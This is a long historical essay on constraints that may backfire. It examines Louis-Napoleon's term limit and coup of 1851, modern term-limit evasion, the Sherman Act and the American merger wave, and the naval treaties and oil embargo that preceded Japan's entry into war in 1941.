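In November 1848 France's new republic adopted a constitution under which all adult men would directly elect a president. Price writes in *The French Second Empire* that it gave the president substantial executive power in the interests of social order. The army had crushed a large workers' rising in Paris that June. A president with millions of votes and control of the civil service might use both to stay in office for good. To prevent this, the constitution limited him to one four-year term, after which he had to wait four years before running again. Changing the rule required three quarters of the votes in the Assembly.

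A month later Louis-Napoleon, a nephew of Napoleon I, won the presidency with 5.5 million votes, about three-quarters of the total. In 1851 he asked for the right to run again. *France Speaks! Petitioning for Louis-Napoleon in 1851* (Palacios Cerezales, 2020) counts more than 1.6 million signatures in favour of changing the constitution, from roughly one in six adult men. The petition was the largest in nineteenth-century France.

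Palacios Cerezales found that provincial newspapers and committees had started the petition campaign before officials joined in, although republicans dismissed it as the government's work. Three communes in the Dordogne rewrote the petition to say plainly that they wanted Louis-Napoleon re-elected. The interior minister, Léon Faucher, supported a change but reprimanded prefects who had let town councils petition as official bodies. Some prefects ignored him. One of them, Charlemagne Maupas, who was head of the Paris police by December, reported directly to the president and asked his subordinates to find a man in each promising commune who could lead the canvassing.

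In July 1851, the Assembly voted 446 to 278 in favor of the revision. This was 62 percent support, but 97 votes short of the 543 needed. The revision would also have failed under a two-thirds rule but passed under a three-fifths rule.

In November Louis-Napoleon made one more attempt through the Assembly, asking it to restore the vote to the men it had disenfranchised in 1850. He argued partly that this would improve the chances of revision. The Assembly refused. Before dawn on 2 December troops occupied Paris, and the police arrested leading deputies at home. Louis-Napoleon dissolved the Assembly and announced the return of universal male suffrage. The deputies who managed to meet declared that he had forfeited his office, but the soldiers obeyed him and put down resistance in Paris and the provinces.

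Later that month Louis-Napoleon held a plebiscite, a yes-or-no vote of the whole electorate. About 7.4 million voted for his new powers and about 650,000 against. Martial law was in force in many departments at the time. A new constitution gave him ten years in office. In December 1852, after a second plebiscite, he became Emperor Napoleon III and ruled until 1870.

### Would he have seized power anyway?

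Louis-Napoleon sought power before the term limit existed. He tried to seize it at Strasbourg in 1836 and at Boulogne in 1840. Price reports that when he heard of the revolution of February 1848, he told his cousin that the Republic had been proclaimed and "I must be its master." By the summer of 1850, supporters were circulating petitions for an empire. A second term might therefore have satisfied him only for a while.

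Louis-Napoleon made his earlier coup attempts, which Price calls farcical, as a pretender outside the government. In 1851 he was president, and he spent months trying to change the rule against his immediate re-election by legal means. More than 50,000 people in the Marne signed petitions for an immediate vote to extend his powers, which would have broken the constitution. According to Palacios Cerezales, the government wanted to avoid any such move. Had the revision passed, Louis-Napoleon would very probably have won the election of 1852. He would then have faced an elected Assembly that could oppose him. After the coup he had no such opponent, and within a year he was emperor.

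The timing of the elections also helped Louis-Napoleon find allies. Both the presidency and the Assembly were due for election in 1852, and many conservatives feared the left would win. They saw him as the only candidate who could hold their quarrelling factions together, but the constitution barred him from running. If he had been allowed to run, they would have had less reason to welcome a coup.

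The term limit probably brought Louis-Napoleon's personal rule forward by some years. There is less reason to think it determined whether France stayed a republic or became an empire. A two-term limit would have created the same deadline in 1856, after he had had four more years to place loyal officers. With no limit, he could have stayed in office as long as he kept winning elections, and he might have become as dominant without a coup.

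### How often modern presidents try to stay

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers every country with presidential term limits since 2000, apart from some very small or unusual ones. It found 234 cases in 106 countries, up to August 2018, where a president reached the end of the last permitted term. Somebody made a serious attempt to get round the limit in 60 of those cases. The paper describes this as about a third, though 60 out of 234 is 26 percent. The share was about half outside the strongest democracies.

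An attempt counted only if it involved either a formal step, such as a proposed amendment or a court case, or concrete action by the president together with protests or intimidation. Joking about a third term did not count. Six of the 60 attempts were for the benefit of a past or future president. The table shows the main method used in each attempt.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
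| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Asking the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor whom the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |
| All methods | 60 | 40 |

A third of the attempts failed. Presidents got round the limit in 40 of 234 cases, or about 17 percent. Amendments that failed usually did so because of popular resistance. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliaments. Courts stopped only one attempt, by Álvaro Uribe in Colombia in 2010, and they helped the president in 30 percent of the successful ones.

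Versteeg and colleagues classified none of the 60 attempts as ignoring the constitution outright, though an earlier study they cite found nine such cases between 1870 and 1993. In modern terms, Louis-Napoleon's campaign for revision was an ordinary amendment attempt, a kind that failed in 15 of 40 cases. His coup five months later has no equivalent in their data.

Even when a president successfully evades the limit, it has usually failed rather than backfired, because he ends up roughly where he would have been without it. The limit could backfire if evading it required him to take control of the courts or rewrite the whole constitution, and he gained powers he would not otherwise have sought. Versteeg and colleagues do not measure how often that happens.

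Limits also deter some presidents from trying to stay. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay but knew the attempt would never succeed. But the count stops in 2018, and leaders have continued to use the same methods since then. Russia amended its constitution in 2020 so that Vladimir Putin's earlier terms no longer counted, and a year later El Salvador's constitutional judges cleared Nayib Bukele to run again. More recent research has turned to amendment rules. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) studies whether presidents comply more or less when two chambers vote on an amendment jointly instead of separately.

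### Troops, deadlines and a safe exit

A fixed end date can't explain the coups by itself, because nearly every president with a term limit has one and most don't attempt a coup. It helps explain the timing in France, where Louis-Napoleon's chances of changing the law shrank as May 1852 approached. In Caesar's case, Morstein-Marx thinks the law may never have set an exact end date for his command, which left each side free to accuse the other of cheating. A clear date might have eased that dispute, or it might only have given Caesar a deadline for marching.

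The two men differ more clearly from most presidents in their control of troops. Caesar had led his soldiers for years and paid them generously. Louis-Napoleon had been able to choose his commanders before the coup. Modern presidents also command armies, at least on paper, but soldiers have become less willing to decide who governs. Versteeg and colleagues cite a count of 61 coups and coup attempts in the 1960s and two in 2017.

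Both men were also popular. Mass protest has been the most effective obstacle to modern presidents who try to stay in office, but it was a weaker one against Caesar, whom the Roman crowd admired, and Louis-Napoleon, who had won three quarters of the vote. Many people resisted the coup of 1851, but the army stayed loyal to Louis-Napoleon, and the plebiscite suggests that the resisters were a minority, even allowing for the repression.

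A safe exit lets someone give up power without losing their freedom, property or political future, and without depending on the goodwill of rivals. Caesar had no exit he could trust once the consuls refused to let him keep two legions until his election. The mutual disarmament that 370 senators supported was less dangerous for his opponents and would have spared him from disarming alone, but he would still have had to trust a hostile consul to run the election.

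Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarian presidents comply more readily with a limit that lets them come back after a break. Other political forces can grow stronger during the break. This is plausible as a general tendency, but Louis-Napoleon had that option and did not take it. He could have left office in 1852, at 44, and run again in 1856, but he would have had to give up the army and the administration for four years and hope that his successor let him return.

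## The Sherman Act and the American merger wave of 1895 to 1904

Caesar and Louis-Napoleon broke the rules that limited them, but American manufacturers in the 1890s had an easier way around theirs. The Sherman Act of 1890 banned competitors from agreeing on prices, but for years many lawyers believed that it left them free to merge. Between 1895 and 1904, manufacturers merged on a scale the country had never seen. If the law was the reason, it backfired by leading manufacturers to substitute mergers for price agreements, since a merger usually concentrates an industry more.

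### Cartels, trusts, holding companies and mergers

In a cartel, firms stay independent but agree on prices or divide up the market. Each firm keeps its own profits, so each is tempted to undercut the others in secret. In a trust, the owners of several companies hand their shares to a board of trustees, who run all the companies together. A holding company gets the same control by owning the other companies' shares itself. A merger combines the firms into one company. Americans of the time called almost any big business a "trust."

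Standard Oil tried several of these forms. Its share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4 percent to 90 percent during the 1870s, according to *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux, 2019). The refiners had first agreed to limit competition, but the agreement collapsed in 1872. John D. Rockefeller, the company's president, dismissed such arrangements as "ropes of sand" and bought out his rivals instead, helped by secret discounts from the railroads.

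Ohio did not let one corporation own shares in another, so Standard Oil's lawyers designed a trust to hold the company's acquisitions. In 1892 the Ohio Supreme Court ordered the company to leave the trust. Standard Oil moved to New Jersey, where the law allowed holding companies, and kept its monopoly.

### The Act and its first rulings

More than a dozen states passed antitrust laws before Congress passed the Sherman Act, which President Benjamin Harrison signed on 2 July 1890. The Act has two main sections. Section 1 outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade" between the states or with foreign nations, and Section 2 makes it an offence to monopolise such trade or to try to (Collins, *Merger Antitrust Law*, 2024). The courts had to decide whether a company could still buy its competitors.

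The Supreme Court first interpreted the Act in *E. C. Knight* (1895). The American Sugar Refining Company, which had about 60 percent of the country's refining capacity, had bought four refineries in Philadelphia, and the Court let it keep them. The justices distinguished manufacturing from interstate commerce and reasoned that Congress had not tried to limit a corporation's right to acquire property. Under the ruling, the Act could still apply to contracts for selling goods across state lines.

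In *Trans-Missouri* (March 1897), five of the nine justices ruled that an association of railroads could not fix freight rates. They made clear that similar agreements between manufacturers would also be illegal. Another group of railroads had drafted its agreement to satisfy the antitrust law, but lost in *Joint Traffic* (October 1898). In *Addyston Pipe*, the courts extended the ban to a manufacturers' cartel. William Howard Taft, then an appeals judge, wrote the first decision in February 1898, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1899.

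Many lawyers concluded that the Act allowed competing firms to merge but barred them from agreeing on prices. In 1896 Attorney General Judson Harmon wrote that the Act, as the Court had interpreted it, did not apply to even the most complete monopolies formed by combining competitors. John Griggs, a later attorney general, took the same view of the mergers of 1898 and 1899.

### The size of the wave

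*Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?* (Bittlingmayer 1984) gives the number of manufacturing and mining firms that disappeared into mergers each year.

| Year | Firms that disappeared | Antitrust rulings |
|---|---|---|
| 1895 | 43 | *E. C. Knight* |
| 1896 | 26 | |
| 1897 | 69 | *Trans-Missouri* |
| 1898 | 303 | *Addyston Pipe* (appeals court), *Joint Traffic* |
| 1899 | 1,208 | *Addyston Pipe* (Supreme Court) |
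| 1900 | 340 | |
| 1901 | 423 | |
| 1902 | 379 | |
| 1903 | 142 | |
| 1904 | 79 | *Northern Securities* |

Until 1902, roughly nine in ten of these firms disappeared when several competitors combined at once, and other companies bought the rest one at a time. Lamoreaux counts about 1,800 firms that disappeared into nearly 160 combinations of direct competitors. By her conservative estimate, about half of the new companies started with more than 40 percent of their markets, and about a third with more than 70 percent.

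The share of American industry that took part is less certain. The new companies' capital equalled 53 percent of the value of all manufacturing and mining, but that figure counts some factories two or three times because their owners merged repeatedly. By another estimate, only about 15 percent of plants and workers were involved in mergers between 1887 and 1904. Bittlingmayer estimates that a quarter to a half of industry took part.

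### Why a ban on agreements could lead to mergers

Anyone who blames the antitrust law for the merger wave has to explain why firms that wanted a monopoly had not already merged. Bittlingmayer's answer is that merging had a drawback. Charles Flint, who organised many of the mergers, explained at the time that a man who owned a factory had every reason to run it carefully, but had only a small stake in its profits once it belonged to a large company.

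Suppose the pipe makers in a region can charge $20 a ton before outsiders start to compete. Independent foundries can make pipe for $16 a ton, but a merged company spends $17 because its managers are less careful. If a cartel holds 80 percent of the time and earns no extra profit when it breaks down, its members make $3.20 a ton on average. A merged company makes $3, so the owners prefer the cartel. If a ban makes the cartel hold only 60 percent of the time, its members average $2.40 a ton, so the owners merge.

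In general, firms merge if

P − M > x(P − C),

where P is the highest price they can charge, M the merged company's cost, C the cartel members' cost and x the share of the time that the cartel holds. A ban on cartels lowers x and may raise C, since the members have to pay lawyers. Either change favours merging.

A ban can have this effect even if the firms don't want a monopoly. Bittlingmayer gives an example in which two cabs, each with two seats, compete for three passengers to the airport. Each trip costs the driver $6, however many people are in the cab, and each passenger will pay up to $7. The drivers undercut each other until the fare reaches $3, at which even a full cab only covers its cost, and one driver gives up. The other raises the fare to $7, which brings the first one back. The price never settles unless the drivers agree on a fare, merge, or someone sets a fare for them. A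 foundry with large fixed costs may face the same problem in a recession, so its owner may want an agreement just to survive.

### Addyston Pipe

The *Addyston Pipe* defendants were six makers of cast-iron pipe, which was so heavy that freight costs limited competition between distant sellers. In 1893, shipping a ton of pig iron about 400 miles from Alabama to Cincinnati cost $2.75, as much as 31 percent of the iron's delivered price, and the freight rate for pipe was the same. Each region therefore probably had only a few sellers.

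After Taft's decision in February 1898, the trade journal *Iron Age* predicted that the ruling might drive the six defendants "to actual consolidation", which its editors thought would be worse for the public than the cartel. The defendants merged later that year. If they had been equal in size, with no other competitors, the merger would have raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index from about 1,670 to 10,000.

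That comparison exaggerates the change in economic power, because the six firms were already setting prices together. But a cartel member can leave or cheat, which gives customers some hope of a lower price. After a merger, the foundry managers all work for the same company and can't start a price war with each other.

### Evidence from timing, lawyers and statistics

In Bittlingmayer's quarterly figures, mergers increased at about the same time as the main rulings or soon after. Eight firms disappeared through merger in the first quarter of 1897, when the Court decided *Trans-Missouri*, and none in the second. Mergers then reached record levels. In the first quarter of 1898, when Taft decided *Addyston Pipe*, 132 firms disappeared.

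If mergers followed a ruling very closely, that can be evidence against the ruling as their cause, because owners need time to value their factories and divide up the shares. Owners must have been discussing many of the early 1898 mergers before Taft's decision. Bittlingmayer warns that the lag between rulings and mergers could vary and that his figures cannot show unambiguously what caused the mergers. The economy was also recovering from a depression in the same months, which would have encouraged mergers under any law.

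Company records give more direct evidence in a few industries. In 1903 the executives of the explosives manufacturer du Pont asked two lawyers how to organise their businesses. Both stressed that the existing mixture of cartel agreements and separate subsidiaries was "absolutely illegal". One of them cited *E. C. Knight* and *Addyston Pipe*, advised against any tangle of contracts with other firms and recommended a single corporation. Du Pont consolidated that year. This shows that the law influenced du Pont, but the merger wave had peaked four years earlier.

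The shoe-machinery merger, conceived in 1898, fits the wave better. A lawyer who took part later testified that he had insisted on a complete merger because of an "indefinite fear" that a looser arrangement might count as restraint of trade. Railroads also changed how they cooperated. Between 1899 and 1902, the share of the country's track owned by railroads with at least 1,000 miles rose from 57 to 65 percent. Other railroads formed "communities of interest", in which the same investors bought into rival lines and discouraged them from competing.

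Flint told a government commission that the laws against agreements had been one of the strongest reasons for the mergers. He knew the business well, but he made his living arranging mergers, so he had an interest in blaming Congress for them.

The main difficulty for the theory is that the government rarely sued. It brought only seven cases against agreements between competitors from 1895 to 1899, while hundreds of cartels were probably operating. The historian Hans Thorelli therefore thought that calling the two railroad rulings decisive was a vast exaggeration. Bittlingmayer replies that a lawsuit also meant bad publicity and lost time for managers. Cartel members also cooperate because they expect to gain from it for years, so the mere prospect of a ban could tempt them to cheat at once.

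The pipe example shows how a small legal risk could make firms merge if they were already close to preferring a merger. But firms in dozens of industries merged within about two years, and it is unlikely that all of them were that close to preferring it.

Bittlingmayer also related yearly mergers from 1896 to 1920 to stock prices and the number of antitrust cases. To fit the data, he had to treat 1899 and the years 1898 to 1902 as special cases. This shows only that there was a wave, and he admits that enough special cases could explain almost any series. Over the whole period, years with more mergers tended to come just before years with more antitrust cases. He suggests that firms knew about a stricter policy before the government filed its cases, but officials may also have filed more cases because of the mergers.

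In *The Supreme Court and the Trusts*, Smythe (2005) rejects the theory, arguing that the rulings and the mergers were both responses to the same changes in technology and business, and that the timing was largely a coincidence. He also argues that the early decisions were consistent, and that firms would have had to misunderstand them badly to merge because of them. But firms act on the legal advice they receive, and the letters of two attorneys general show that well-informed lawyers thought mergers were safe.

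### Price wars after the panic of 1893

Naomi Lamoreaux's *The Great Merger Movement* (1985) offers the main alternative explanation for the merger wave, a combination of three developments. Manufacturers had adopted mass production, which needs expensive plants. Many of the industries that did so then grew extraordinarily fast after 1887. In 1893 a financial panic began a deep depression, and demand collapsed.

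A new steel mill has to pay for its machinery whether or not it sells anything. If the mill can make a ton of wire for $20 and owes another $10 a ton on its debts, it loses less by selling at $25 than by standing idle. Its competitors have the same reason to cut their prices. Lamoreaux found that the price wars of the 1890s were so severe that ordinary cartels could not stop them.

Fast growth made a price war more likely. The chapter *Quantitative and qualitative evidence on the great merger movement* (1985) describes firms in young industries as having heavy debts, few loyal customers and little idea how their competitors would react to a price cut. Wire nail makers fit this description, and they fought a price war and then merged. Steel rail makers did not form a similar combination.

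Both industries had cartels and faced the same federal law, so the ban on agreements cannot by itself explain why only one of them merged in this way. The ban could still have affected both, if the wire-nail makers had more to gain from cooperating and so were quicker to look for a legal way to do it.

Standard Oil's history also supports Lamoreaux's account. Rockefeller gave up on agreements and bought his rivals in the 1870s, long before the Sherman Act, because the agreements kept breaking down. His case shows that firms did not need a ban to move from cartels to mergers.

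### The stock market and New Jersey's company law

Lamoreaux thinks rising share prices at the end of the decade gave struggling manufacturers a chance to merge. An organiser could combine several factories, sell shares in the new company to the public and pay the old owners out of the proceeds. The economist George Stigler thought the stock market mattered even more, because it let owners collect the value of a future monopoly immediately.

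The number of shares traded in New York roughly tripled between 1896 and 1899, but the number of companies on the exchange did not rise noticeably. Bittlingmayer doubts that the market improved fast enough to cause the mergers, and points out that investors had been trading railroad shares for decades. He suggests that the mergers may instead have created the demand for a larger market. Both effects are possible, since a successful sale of shares in one merged company makes the next sale easier.

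New Jersey's company law is a weaker explanation for the timing. The state had allowed holding companies since the late 1880s, about nine years before the wave, and firms already had other ways to combine. Holding companies became popular only after the wave had begun. The law probably made mergers cheaper to arrange, but it can't explain why so many happened in 1899.

### Britain and Germany

British courts refused to enforce cartel agreements but did not punish firms for making them, so a British manufacturer could fix prices with competitors without risking prosecution. Yet Britain also had a merger wave in the late 1890s. The number of manufacturing firms that disappeared rose from 11 in 1893 to 255 in 1899, so a wave could start without a law like the Sherman Act.

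It is much harder to tell from Britain how large the American wave would have been without the Act, because the answer depends on how the wave is measured. American firm disappearances in manufacturing rose about 38-fold from their low in 1896 to their peak, compared with about 23-fold in Britain. If they had risen only 23-fold, about 600 firms would have disappeared in 1899 instead of 979. By this measure, the Act would seem to have added about 380 disappearances that year. But the capital of the merged companies rose more in Britain, by about 109-fold against 66-fold, and by that measure the Act would seem to have slowed the wave.

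Mergers in the two countries were also concentrated in different industries. Textiles, food and drink accounted for nearly 60 percent of the British firms that disappeared through merger, while metals dominated the American wave. From 1895 to 1905, American mergers involved about 17 times as much capital as British ones, a much bigger gap than the difference in the size of the two economies. But steelworks are larger than breweries, and Bittlingmayer notes that a proper comparison would need the size and number of firms in each industry.

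German courts upheld cartel agreements, and Flint thought this was why Germany had fewer mergers. This supports Bittlingmayer, because firms that could enforce their agreements in court had less reason to merge. But Flint's remark is only an observer's impression, and Smythe describes the merger movement as common to most industrialised countries. Even if Germany did have fewer mergers, its industry was not necessarily more competitive, because cartels still let firms set prices together.

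### Closing the gap between agreement and merger

The belief that mergers were safe lasted until President Theodore Roosevelt's government sued Northern Securities, a holding company that combined competing railroads. In 1904 the Supreme Court ruled against the company by five votes to four. The number of firms absorbed in mergers had already fallen from 379 in 1902 to 142 in 1903, while the case was in progress. It averaged 100 a year from 1905 to 1914, according to *The Merger Movement from 1895 Through 1920*. The ruling probably contributed to the decline, but many of the firms with the most to gain from merging had already done so.

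In 1911 the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil and American Tobacco. It held that size alone did not make a company illegal, and that the government had to show that the company intended to shut out competitors. Congress added more specific prohibitions in the Clayton Act of 1914 and created the Federal Trade Commission to enforce them. The Clayton Act restricted the purchase of a competitor's shares, but a company could still buy the competitor's factories until Congress closed that loophole in 1950.

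Between 1920 and 1929 the government brought 86 cases against agreements between competitors but was lenient towards mergers, and a second merger wave ran from 1925 to 1929. Bittlingmayer thinks firms were again substituting mergers for agreements, although share prices were also rising sharply.

After 1950 companies kept merging, but many now bought firms in unrelated industries. A cigarette company that buys a coffee company grows without gaining a larger share of either market. This was also substitution, but the new mergers concentrated individual markets less than the ones they replaced.

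The government relaxed its policy on mergers in the early 1980s. Comanor (2020) writes in *The Antitrust Revolution* that officials then routinely approved large mergers between competitors, and concentration in major industries rose steeply. Bittlingmayer, who favours the more lenient policy, agrees in *Regulation* (2002) that mergers increased after it began. He adds that officials became stricter only towards agreements between competitors, so the 1890s difference in the treatment of mergers and agreements partly returned. New ways of financing takeovers also encouraged mergers in the 1980s. Still, the increase is a reason not to blame antitrust law in general for the merger wave of the 1890s, since a law that restricted mergers as well as agreements might have prevented much of it.

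### How much of the wave the law explains

If manufacturers had still been free to fix prices in 1898, their cartels might have worked again once demand recovered, in which case the rulings caused many of the mergers. But if the cartels would have kept collapsing, the owners would have merged anyway. Many cartels had already broken down in 1896 and 1897, before *Trans-Missouri*. Lamoreaux attributes this to the recession, while Bittlingmayer suggests that cartel members may have stopped trusting each other because they expected a ban.

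Both explanations fit the wire-nail makers. Their cartel failed in the mid-1890s after rapid growth, as Lamoreaux would expect. Then in April 1898, two months after Taft's decision, fourteen mills merged into the American Steel and Wire Company. Letters showing that the owners considered another cartel and rejected it on legal advice would support Bittlingmayer's explanation. The date of the merger and the history of the price war cannot show whether the owners did this.

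The evidence suggests that the law played a modest role. It probably led firms to merge rather than keep their cartels in industries where cartels were still working, such as cast-iron pipe, and it brought some other mergers forward. *Antitrust and Business Activity* (Bittlingmayer, 1996) reports that the business historian Alfred Chandler also thought attacks on cartels had hastened consolidation. But legal advice is on record for only a few industries, and Britain had a merger wave without a ban on cartels. The rulings therefore probably caused only a minority of the mergers, though there is no reliable way to estimate the percentage.

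In most industries, the merged companies did not stay dominant for long. Lamoreaux found in *The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895–1904* that most were less efficient than the new competitors that appeared almost immediately. When a merged company raised its prices, it attracted more of these competitors and soon lost much of its market. U.S. Steel was an exception because it controlled enough iron ore to lead its industry for decades. But even Bittlingmayer allows that a company like U.S. Steel might eventually have formed without the antitrust laws.

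## Naval limits and the oil embargo against Japan, 1922 to 1941

When a treaty stopped the navies of the 1920s, including Japan's, from building battleships, they turned to other warships, much as American manufacturers turned to mergers when they could no longer fix prices. Japan more or less kept to the treaty for fourteen years, then left it without a war. In 1941 it faced a much harsher constraint, an oil embargo, and within five months it attacked the United States.

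### The Washington treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922). They abandoned their building programmes for capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that formed the core of a fleet, and agreed to build new ones only as replacements. The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, according to the copy held by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1924). At that size, the United States could have fifteen ships and Japan nine.

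The signatories also had to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of capital ships, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025). That is nearly as much as the 1.7 million tons they could keep, though the scrapping figure comes from conference slides and may be rough. How much money this saved depends on how long the powers would otherwise have kept building, which nobody can know.

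Japan had good reason to accept a limit. When the talks began, it had 55 percent as many capital ships as the United States but a GDP only 18 percent as large, according to the reference article *Washington Naval Treaty*, so it would probably have fallen far behind in an open race. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, recognised that a treaty would hold back the American fleet as well as his own, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

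Other Japanese officers wanted a ratio of 10:7 instead of 10:6, a difference of only 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. According to Zimm's *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*, Japanese strategists assumed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50 percent larger than the defending one. At 10:7 the American fleet would be 43 percent larger, which was not quite enough, but at 10:6 it would be 67 percent larger. American planners used a different rule, by which a fleet lost a tenth of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles it sailed from its main base. After 3,000 miles, ten American ships would be only as effective as seven, making them equal to a Japanese fleet of seven and slightly stronger than a fleet of six.

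The treaty made these distances matter more. In Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to add to their fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific (the National Library of New Zealand holds a contemporary printing). The United States therefore could not turn the Philippines or Guam into a strong base close to Japan. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, credits Article XIX with making Japan the dominant military power in the western Pacific. If so, the treaty limited Japan's share of the world's battleships while strengthening its position near home. But the treaty backfired in this way only if Congress would otherwise have paid for large bases in the Philippines. That seems doubtful, since Congress didn't even pay for all the cruisers and destroyers the United States was allowed.

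### Cruisers, carriers and submarines

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit the number of cruisers, and it did not limit submarines at all. Navies that could not build battleships built large cruisers instead, many of them at the limit.

The treaty capped each navy's total carrier tonnage, at 81,000 tons for Japan, but the navies had so few carriers that most of their allowance was unused. According to the U.S. Navy, the treaty also let each signatory convert two capital-ship hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Carriers below 10,000 tons did not count towards the total.

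In 1930 the same powers met in London to close some of these gaps. Under the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps text), they agreed to start no replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. The United States, Britain and Japan also accepted total limits on their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan then tried to get more fighting power out of each permitted ton, and its designs came out too heavy. It listed the carriers *Hiryu* and *Soryu* at 10,500 tons, but Zimm puts them at more than 18,000. Its *Nachi* class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by at least 1,000 tons.

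The treaties probably did not give Japan its lead in carriers, though this substitution may look like backfire in hindsight because carriers turned out to be the more dangerous weapon. In December 1941 Japan had ten carriers in the Pacific and the United States had three. The treaties had limited Japan's carriers, and some of them entered service after the treaties had lapsed. The United States had also divided its fleet between two oceans.

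### The quarrel in the Japanese navy

Historians call the two sides in the Japanese navy the treaty faction and the fleet faction. Both started from the fact that American industry could outbuild Japan's. Katō Tomosaburō concluded that Japan should accept any reasonable agreement that kept the Americans from doing so. His chief naval aide in Washington, Katō Kanji, thought war with the United States was inevitable and that Japan had to prepare for it as thoroughly as possible.

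The fleet faction gained influence after the London treaty. The navy had hoped to make up for the ratio by wearing down an approaching American fleet with submarines and light ships before the main battle. Zimm reports that Japanese officers tested this plan extensively in war games and never made it work. In 1934 Japan announced that it would leave both treaties when they expired in 1936, and its designers immediately started work on battleships far above the old limits.

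By then the ratio had moved in Japan's favour. The United States had built so little that in 1936 the American and Japanese fleets stood at close to 10:7 in total tonnage, the ratio the Japanese navy had asked for in 1922. The naval limits had encouraged this American restraint, and Japan ended them even though it had gained the most from that restraint.

The treaty system ultimately failed to prevent war, but it did not provoke a preventive bid for dominance. It kept the ratio between the fleets roughly steady, so even a Japanese admiral who resented the ratio could wait, because he had no reason to think that his chances would be much worse in five years.

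### Oil and American shipyards

By July 1940 Japan had been fighting in China for three years, and Germany had conquered France. That month Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorized a 70 percent increase in American naval tonnage, including 18 carriers. Most of these ships would take years to build. Japan therefore learned in 1940 that it would be much weaker relative to the United States from about 1943.

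The American government restricted exports to Japan in stages. In July 1940 it banned sales of high-octane aviation fuel and some grades of scrap iron. It extended the ban to all scrap iron in September and to steel in December, but still allowed sales of ordinary oil. Japan imported 90 percent of its oil and bought 75 to 80 percent of it from the United States, according to the strategist Jeffrey Record (2009) in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*. The only other convenient source was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Japan's dependence on American oil gave the American government leverage, and it has sought similar leverage over China since 2022 through chip export controls.

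On 26 July 1941, after Japanese troops had moved into southern French Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Japanese buyers then needed a licence for each export and a permit to release the money for it. Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing because he thought a complete embargo would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. But hardliners in the State and Treasury departments refused every application, and Britain and the Netherlands froze Japan's assets too. When Roosevelt found out in August that the oil had stopped, he let the embargo stand. Record treats this as a partial embargo that officials made total, while Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy dating from the years after the First World War.

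Estimates of how long Japan's oil stocks would last varied. Record gives 18 to 24 months of normal consumption, and less in a major campaign. Admiral Nagano Osami, chief of the naval staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough for a year and a half of war. In *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*, Suzuki (1941) expected liquid fuel reserves to run out by the following June or July, only nine or ten months away, even with strict rationing. The officials probably assumed different rates of use.

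The navy also forecast its strength relative to the American fleet. The ship ratios in the table come from Record and exclude battle losses. The aircraft figures come from a postwar study, ibiblio's *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*. They count only naval aircraft for Japan but both naval and army aircraft for the United States, because Japan's army pilots could not fight over the sea.

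| Year | Japanese naval tonnage as a share of American | Japanese aircraft output | American aircraft output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 70 percent | | |
| 1942 | 65 percent | 4,000 | 47,900 |
| 1943 | 50 percent | 8,000 | 85,000 |
| 1944 | 30 percent | 12,000 | over 100,000 |

The forecast for ships was reasonable. In December 1941 the United States had 82 surface warships under construction and Japan had 21. During the war, American yards built 8,812 naval vessels and Japanese yards built 589.

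Japan was losing strength because the embargo was draining its fuel, but the American building programme would have changed the naval balance even if the oil had kept coming. Congress had passed that programme largely because of the war in Europe. The embargo alone therefore can't explain why Japanese leaders felt that time was against them, though it brought the problem forward from 1943 to 1942.

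### The conferences of autumn 1941

Japan's ministers and military chiefs made the main decisions at liaison conferences and confirmed them at imperial conferences, in the Emperor's presence. Many of their statements survive, so their reasoning is much better documented than Caesar's.

At the Imperial Conference of 6 September 1941, Admiral Nagano, Chief of the Naval General Staff, said that Japan would find it hard to oppose American forces by the second half of 1942, and that delay "can prove disastrous" (Nagano, 1941, *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*). He also admitted that Japan had no means of invading the United States or breaking its will to fight. He hoped to seize the oil and strategic islands of the south quickly and then hold out. The conference agreed that Japan would decide on war if negotiations showed no prospect of success by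 early October, according to the University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*.

Prime Minister Konoe Fumimaro wanted to keep talking after the deadline and to concede temporarily on withdrawing troops from China. War Minister Tojo Hideki refused, and Konoe resigned. Tojo succeeded him on 18 October, with instructions from the Emperor to reconsider the whole policy.

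The review that followed considered what would happen if Japan waited until March 1942. ibiblio's *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941) records two answers. The study of foreign relations favoured March, since by then the Soviet Union would be weaker and Britain would have to defend more places. The military study found that waiting would make an attack "absolutely impossible". Allied air strength in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies had grown by a little over 10 percent in two months, and about 4,000 more soldiers were arriving in the Philippines and Malaya every month. The conference adopted the military view and recommended starting the war no later than early December.

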